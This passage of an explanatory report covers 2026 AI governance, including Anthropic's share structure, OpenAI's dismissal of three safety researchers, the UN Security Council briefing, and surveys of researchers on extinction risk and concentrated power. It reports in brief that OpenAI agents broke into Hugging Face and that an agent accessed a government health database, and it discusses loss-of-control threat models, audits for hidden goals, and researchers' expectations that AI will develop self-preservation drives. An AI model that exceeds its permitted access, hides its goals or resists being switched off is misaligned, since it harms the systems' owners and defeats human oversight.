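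The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. People with such different views can support the statement for opposite reasons. A safety researcher may object mainly to weakened safety pledges, and an accelerationist to lobbying for regulation.

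*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organizers' more specific charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a central advantage, that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. The last charge is especially relevant to Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible, because a company that has set no conditions in advance can always find a reason to continue. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will still slow down, but for a period it chose itself.

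The statement is less useful for comparing companies. OpenAI and Google are racing too, and OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. A reader could agree that this image is misleading and still think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck.

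Amodei answered the accusation of racing in his essay 12 days later. He wrote that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

### Who controls Anthropic

In January, Amodei included AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. Anthropic's 26 October filing to sell shares to the public shows how far the company has limited its own leaders. Fortune reported in October that public shareholders would have almost no control.

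The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through one special share held by their joint company, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this would not reduce the special share's voting power. That power ends only after the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

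This arrangement protects the founders from a shareholder revolt whether they delay a profitable model or hurry to release it. The trust is therefore the main check on them inside the company, since a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. Its trustees look more independent than the directors of OpenAI's foundation, most of whom also sit on OpenAI's board. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules allow amendments, so its strength depends on whose consent an amendment needs.

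Courts, regulators and competitors can also restrain Anthropic, so its founders do not hold unchecked power. But the trustees are a small group, and they would have to judge AI systems that even the company's researchers don't fully understand. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a training run. Without such a law, Anthropic largely decides for itself when its promise to stop applies.

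### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Insiders can warn the public only if they will risk their jobs or trust their employer not to punish them. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the newspaper reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organization.

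In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Kelvin Chan (2026) of the Associated Press gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

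The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company needs rules about confidential material because details of a security flaw, for example, could help an attacker. An employee can break such a rule with good intentions. But OpenAI did not explain what kind of information the researchers had mishandled, though it could probably have done so without revealing the information itself.

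Whichever account of the dismissals is right, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an evaluator, and can't tell which rule they broke, will probably say less to the next evaluator. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement within the company. Axios could still report in November what many employees thought about the unreleased models, but press reports are a poor substitute for an engineer telling an evaluator that a test result looks wrong. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but many useful conversations with an evaluator would concern much smaller problems. A law that puts evaluators inside every frontier company would therefore also have to protect the employees who talk to them.

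## How governments, courts and voters responded in 2026

In September 2026 Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that voluntary restraint by companies like theirs would not be enough, as Swartz (2026) reported in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards*. That autumn governments responded with speeches, a voluntary accord, draft export controls and some research money, few of which required companies to do anything.

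### The Security Council meeting

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI for 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

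Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists; concentration of power; and loss of control. The text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, includes these requests:

- Developers should show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy.
- Governments should license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.
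- Developers should have to carry liability insurance.
- Developers should report all security incidents, and countries should agree on what counts as one.
- Countries should support technical methods that make AI safe by design, and guarantee their use through international agreements.

Compulsory insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful. Suppose an insurer thinks a company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Covering that risk costs at least

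0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

If better containment halves the chance of an accident, the premium can fall by $50 million, so the company saves money as long as the containment costs less than that. But no insurer could pay for damage on the scale of a large national economy, and after human extinction nobody would be alive to make a claim. Insurance would also do little about concentrated power, because it covers accidents, and a company making a government dependent on it is not an accident.

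Bengio's requests about power were much vaguer. He wanted "real global dialogue" about how companies develop AI, and said everyone should share in decisions that affect everyone. None of his specific measures would limit how much of the technology one company or country could own.

The chief executives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made similar speeches to the UN Security Council. Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*) and that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, 2026, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman proposed common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure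 channels for sharing newly found weaknesses. Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify that countries keep their commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Xinhua did not report either man proposing licences or compulsory insurance, which would cost the companies most.

Both executives asked countries to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country. But their proposals covered weapons, tests and incidents, and would not make their own companies any smaller.

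Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", according to Xinhua. Attackers may have stronger systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries may have stronger systems than everyone else. He suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents do. Investigators of the July attack on his company had relied on such records, which OpenAI let them read. Publishing the records would let many more people check the findings, but the record of a successful attack may also show others how to repeat it. Delangue also wanted wider use of open-source AI, which would benefit Hugging Face because it hosts open models.

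### What the member states said

Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said the executives were "telling us in stark terms that it cannot be left to them". He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said countries must now regulate AI as they had regulated the atom.

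China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mostly about power between countries. He said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, criticized unnamed major powers for seeking "digital hegemony", and recommended open-source models. Russia's representative agreed that people must keep control of AI but said each state should decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese report on the meeting.

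Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He had already said the same thing more bluntly at a February summit in New Delhi, as AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The Council made no decision that binds a company or a country. The meeting was a briefing, in which invited experts speak and members respond, and news reports mention no vote or resolution. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding resolution. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was "not in the driver’s seat" on AI but "hasn’t been kicked out of the car yet".

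### The White House moves from "hoaxes" to auditors

US officials had at first dismissed the warnings. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a senior Pentagon official called the talk of extinction a "doom loop" (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). On 14 September President Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes" (AFP, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). But the attack on Hugging Face had already happened, and OpenAI itself had disclosed it.

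Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of the same day required federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI. By signing, the companies were therefore not agreeing that machines would soon surpass people.

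On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Bloomberg, which reported the speech, also quoted him as saying that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management.

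These statements are more consistent than they sound. The administration had come to accept that AI needed some precautions, but still opposed laws that would force companies to take them. On 3 December it set deadlines for the accord. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors was thus a month before the deadline for the standards. Auditors could start by learning how a company works, but could not judge whether it met the standards until those were settled.

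The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. OpenAI had already dropped its 2023 promise of computing power for safety research. The government could still pressure a company by withholding contracts, but that depends on the president's wishes at the time. A judge could enforce a statute even if the president had lost interest or preferred to protect the company. A company that hires its own auditor also has influence over the person judging it, which was Karpf's objection to evaluators who work as a company's guests.

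### Congress and the midterm elections

Congress will largely determine whether the promises become legal duties. A safety bill was already before it in October, when Politico published a confidential alternative that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's version would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That would be hard to show for a danger like loss of control, which might give little warning.

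In November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas would be a real change because they oblige companies to produce documents or witnesses. Most of what the public knew about unreleased models had come from the companies themselves or from leaks.

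It is much less clear that voters were responding to the researchers' warnings. WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but they focused on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. Those results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because in an election with such a large swing, a group's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it backed.

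CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. These votes restrained some very large companies, although a company that loses in one town can build in another. The voters' reasons would apply to any large industrial plant, not just to AI data centres.

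Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such a law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. He had said two weeks after the election that he opposed robust regulation.

### Two lawsuits

On 12 November, a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. As Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits relied on existing California laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

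The warnings help the nonprofits because a company whose chief executive has told the Security Council that AI might endanger everyone cannot easily claim that nobody foresaw the danger. But Amodei's warning began "If managed poorly", and Anthropic can answer that it is managing the risk well. The nonprofits must also persuade a judge to stop work on products that hundreds of millions of people use, to prevent harm that has not happened and that experts disagree about.

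If the argument succeeds, it may also make warnings rarer. Lawyers would advise executives to say less, because a company that had warned of the danger would face a greater risk of liability than one that had never mentioned it. Courts could reduce this problem by giving more weight to what companies knew from their own tests than to their public statements.

California's case against OpenAI, filed four days later, is narrower and probably stronger. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A judge could decide that claim without taking a view on superintelligence, because the attack has already happened, the victim is known and investigators have described what the agents did. A judgment would bind only OpenAI, but other companies would learn what a court considers adequate. Both cases were less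 than a month old in early December.

### China and the channel with Washington

Xi Jinping visited Washington in the same week as the Security Council meeting. He said there that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). His statement was milder than Bengio's, but it showed more concern about loss of control than Trump had.

China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Wu described the Chinese account of the summit as light on details. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

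Such a channel could matter a great deal if one country mistook an AI accident for an attack. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might think the US military had done it. US officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident. Chinese officials would have to believe them, though, and a government that had attacked deliberately would say the same thing. The US officials would also have to know what had happened, and they could pass on only what companies noticed and reported.

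On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

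Unlike the White House accord, these controls would be law. They would do little about loss of control, though, because a misaligned system can do harm in the country where it was built, and one that escapes could cross borders without a permit. Foreign customers could use a restricted model but could not run it on their own computers. Fu Cong had warned the Council against this kind of technological dependence three weeks earlier. The exemption for open-source releases would limit that dependence.

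### Canada, Germany and the European Union

Canada and Germany responded mostly with funding. On 16 September they awarded CAN$300 million (US$216 million) to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, to build AI that is safe by design. That is about seven times LawZero's initial funding, but less than a thousandth of the $250 billion that OpenAI has contracted to spend on Microsoft's computing services. The grant could pay for a good deal of research on how to check AI companies' agents, but not for the public rival to those companies that Bengio proposed in 2023.

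On the same day, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest AI companies to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Those talks are voluntary, but the EU, unlike the US federal government, already has a general law on AI. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company can decline to sign the Act's code of practice, which covers loss of control, but it still has to obey the Act.

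AFP also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to create their own standards body. The companies know more than anyone about how their models fail, so their standards may be technically good. But regulators who lack this expertise often adopt an industry's standards as law. If that happened here, the three companies would have written the rules for anyone competing with them.

### Which danger the measures address

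Most of these measures deal with unsafe AI systems. The table sorts the main ones by whether they bind companies and by what they would do about misaligned AI and about concentrated power.

| Measure | Binds companies? | Misalignment and loss of control | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accord with six companies | No | Safety teams, audits and internal controls | Only if auditors look for it |
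| US–China incident channel | No | Faster warning of accidents | None |
| China's draft export controls | Yes, once final | Little; the stated aim is to prevent misuse | More state control over the technology |
| Canadian and German grant | No | Research on safer AI | Slight, through a nonprofit alternative |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Duty to assess and reduce risks | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
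| Britain's plan for the G20 | No | Common safety standards | None |

The AI Act is the clearest exception. It bans social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and may treat them worse as a result, and it restricts police use of live face recognition. Both rules limit what a government can do with AI even when it works as intended. Competition law also applies to AI companies, and courts can still stop unlawful orders. Governments therefore had some limits on concentrated power, but they mostly relied on laws older than the warnings of 2026.

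Governments can agree on AI accidents more easily than on concentrated power, partly because they all want to prevent accidents. No government wants AI agents to break into its hospitals' computer systems, so even rivals can agree to report such incidents. But each government wants more power for itself and less for other countries. China objected to American dominance, and the United States objected to any global body that might restrain it. Neither proposed limits on how its own leaders could use AI.

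The form of the US measures also matters, because an accord between a president and six companies makes the companies answer to the president, while a statute would make both answer to Congress and the courts. In the November essay, nonplus ranked an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company among the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. No public evidence suggests that the accord was meant as such an alliance, and governments have to talk to the companies they hope to restrain. But private promises to a president, overseen by a task force under the head of national intelligence, would give the public little chance to notice if the relationship changed.

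The auditors could help with this with little extra work. Davidson and colleagues had recommended that audits look for secret loyalties as well as accidental faults, and an auditor already examining a model for hidden goals could check whether any of them favour the company's owner or the president. The minimum standards due in January could require that check and require auditors to send their findings to Congress as well as the White House.

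## What surveys of researchers and the public show

Most of the warnings that reached governments came from a small number of well-known people, such as Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies. Several groups have surveyed other AI researchers to see whether they agree. The two largest surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before the events of 2026.

### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in October 2023, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It invited people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered them $50 and kept the invitation vague so that their views on risk would not affect whether they took part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

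Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, which is lower than Hinton's 10% to 20%. But 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. Most respondents (68%) thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one.

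People who did not reply may think differently. If every one of them would have answered below 10%, the share of all the invited researchers giving at least 10% would be only

0.15 × 38% ≈ 6%

That is an extreme assumption. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in October 2025 using the same answers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample was not full of people with a special interest in the subject. Those who had thought more about it gave a higher median estimate of the chance of extinction, 9% compared with 5%, but people may think about a danger because it already worries them. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on existential risk, funded the survey.

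The well-known scientists who changed their minds in spring 2023 were not part of a general shift. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in the summer of 2022 to 38% in October 2023. Respondents were divided on pace, with 35% saying they would have felt most hopeful about humanity's future if AI progress slowed down and 38% if it sped up. They agreed much more about safety research, and the share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

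### How the wording moved the answers

Each respondent also answered one of three direct questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
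| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Yet the median estimate for the second was twice as high. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably held similar views to begin with. The second question names a specific cause, and people often find an event more likely when they can picture how it would happen.

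The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.5%. A journalist could report either "5%" or "19%" from this survey without misquoting it.

Other groups gave very different numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while people with a good record of forecasting other events put it at 0.38%. In related work, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw example odds of other rare events. The 5% figure is therefore good evidence that many researchers did not dismiss the danger, but it is not a reliable measure of its size.

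AI researchers have also been poor at forecasting AI. In 2023, survey respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Within about three years, AI was solving problems that had been open for decades.

A later panel also underestimated progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, an OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of the questions. The questions change, so later sets may be harder. People who felt safe because AI seemed decades away can no longer rely on that reason, though underestimating the speed of progress is not the same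 as underestimating the danger.

Asking the same people again is a better way to find out whether such surprises change minds than comparing different groups from year to year. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked its panel a question about AI's long-term impact that it had first asked them in summer 2025.

### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 researchers with papers in a large online archive. Many of them apply AI in other sciences, so the sample is broader than that of AI Impacts. The team offered no payment and analysed 4,260 replies, from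 about 4.3% of those invited. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

Only 3% named existential risk as their top worry. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Few named the two dangers in the public warnings, with 4.0% choosing alignment and control and 3.9% choosing the concentration of power.

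The second figure probably understates concern about power. The team classified one researcher's worry about "armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" as malicious use, and another 3.8% of researchers named inequality. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report on the survey, published by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, shows that researchers were also concerned about who sets the research agenda for AI, as Whittaker had been in 2021.

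Karanam, a member of the team, wrote an article headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey question can't support that conclusion. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the top worry, because misinformation is already happening. The UCL and AI Impacts surveys asked different questions, and their results are compatible.

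Each team also chose a question that suited its view of the subject. AI Impacts has long studied existential risk and asked for the probability of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues think talk of extinction has drawn attention away from ordinary social problems, and they let people name any problem. They criticize AI Impacts for treating AI researchers as experts on the future, a criticism that is reasonable given the forecasts about mathematics and programming.

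Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of UCL's respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% saw more risks. It pointed out that the respondents had answered before reasoning models appeared.

### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) attributes the disagreement partly to many AI experts not knowing the arguments. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading AI conference, and 111 took part in the survey.

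Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least

77% + 43% − 100% = 20%

agreed with both statements. Their position is sensible enough. A person can think that the public exaggerates a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

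Field found two clusters of opinion among respondents. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could switch off any that misbehaved. The other saw AI as a possible agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. LeCun and Bengio had disagreed along similar lines in 2023. Of all respondents, 35% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and 51% expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

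The usual argument for the second view is Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals, which researchers call "instrumental convergence". Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. Those who knew it were less likely to think future AI systems would be tools without goals (29%, compared with 41% of the others).

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The cause may also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. People can also know Omohundro's argument without knowing the term for it.

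Field also tested whether reading would change participants' opinions. Each participant read a short text chosen at random, such as an extract by Stuart Russell on alignment or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their views hardly changed, whichever text they read. Only 87 people reached this stage, and each read only one short passage, but the result gives little support to the idea that better explanations would settle the dispute.

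The sample probably leans towards concern. Field did the study during an AI safety fellowship and recruited most of the safety researchers from it, though they made up only about 9% of the sample. Experts who already cared about the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

### Company researchers and academics

Surveys with fixed answers reveal little about people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviews took place almost a year before the warnings of summer 2026, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have influenced the answers.

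The 25 participants were not a representative sample of AI researchers, so the 20 who agreed do not show that 80% of the field does. The interviewers had invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and others at related workshops, and they reached ten through their own contacts and recommendations. This is a good way to find people who have thought about the question, but it gives a poor estimate of how many people worry about it. The paper calls the participants leading researchers, but five were PhD students. Raymond Douglas, one of the team, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team was not neutral about where AI might lead.

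In 18 interviews, participants argued that automated research would make other dangers worse because every AI ability would arrive sooner. In 17, they feared that laws and institutions would fall behind. Field and colleagues write in their summary that concentration of power was among the most frequently raised concerns, but they counted it in only six interviews. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, which is one cause of concentrated power. A fifth expected a public release.

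Participants from frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. One participant said that raising it in universities could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Each side has an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail, but their employers need investors to believe in rapid progress, and people who already believe in it are more likely to apply to work there. Academics have seen many broken promises about AI, but they may be working from older information. By late 2026 the companies' expectation of rapid progress had proved more accurate. That supports their forecasts of what AI can do, but is weaker evidence about whether it will escape control.

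### Questions about power

Much of the survey evidence on concentrated power comes from questions that did not make headlines. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern 11 situations deserved over the next 30 years. Of these respondents, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% said the same of AI making economic inequality worse. Only false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) ranked above authoritarian control, which tied with dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

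A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh of the 11 situations by strength of concern. Respondents therefore worried more about rulers who use AI than about AI that disobeys everyone. But Grace and colleagues did not ask whether respondents found a situation alarming because it was likely or because it would be terrible. Governments already use AI for surveillance, so a respondent could be very concerned about that and still think a rogue AI would be worse. The question also covers only part of the danger from rulers who use AI. A ruler who watches citizens with AI still needs police officers, unlike one who has replaced them with machines. Automation that leaves most people economically powerless, the situation closest to *Gradual Disempowerment*, concerned 47% of respondents.

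Foreign policy experts may be better judges of power than computer scientists. Brandt and Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 of them in 2026 and summarized the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Almost 70% expected frontier AI companies to be the most powerful organizations outside government by 2035, and 75% expected such organizations to gain leverage over states. Their main fears included regulatory capture, lost jobs and the weakening of democracy. Only 5% thought domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep up with AI.

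They disagreed about whether the technology itself would stay concentrated. Of those surveyed, 46% expected only a few organizations or countries to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, while 54% expected dozens. Brandt and Segal think the first group expects ever larger and more expensive models, and the second expects cheaper methods to spread. Barak's worry about huge data centres and the hopes of people who support open models reflect much the same disagreement. The 70% figure does not measure fear of a takeover, because a company can be the most powerful of its kind and still obey the law.

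### What the public fears

The British public is much less hopeful about AI than researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their survey of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among the public, 28% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, about three times the share among researchers. The share who did not think AI could have any positive effect on people's lives was 36% among the public and less than 1% among researchers. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, although those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

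The Pew Research Center published a similar comparison for the United States in 2025, using answers from 1,013 AI experts. The experts were again more optimistic than the public, but O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation. The researchers in the UCL survey and the British public also agreed that the main harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. Researchers and the public seem to disagree more about AI's benefits than about its risks.

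GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about particular risks or uses.

By 2026 the British public worried most about AI's effect on jobs. King's College London surveyed 2,000 members of the public, 1,000 young people, 1,000 university students and 500 employers. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that most people in Britain expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reported that they also doubted the economic gains would be shared fairly. This doubt is closer to the warnings about concentrated power than to those about misalignment, although people can resent an unfair share of the profits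 without fearing that anyone will seize control of the state.

King's published these results in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face and four months before Coxon's resignation, so they can't show whether either event changed opinion. The university plans to repeat the survey.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

Since 2023, critics of the pause letter have argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They then rated their concern about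 various dangers.

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about these harms than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not search the data afterwards for a convenient result. Their findings are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that readers who learn about one danger forget the other.

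The experiment leaves open the more serious possibility that extinction warnings displace other concerns in politics. A person can find two dangers very worrying at once, but a parliament that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for biased hiring software, and newspaper front pages and foundation budgets are limited too. Reading a few headlines in an experiment is also very different from seeing years of news coverage. To test for displacement, researchers would have to compare what legislators debate and what funders pay for before and after the warnings.
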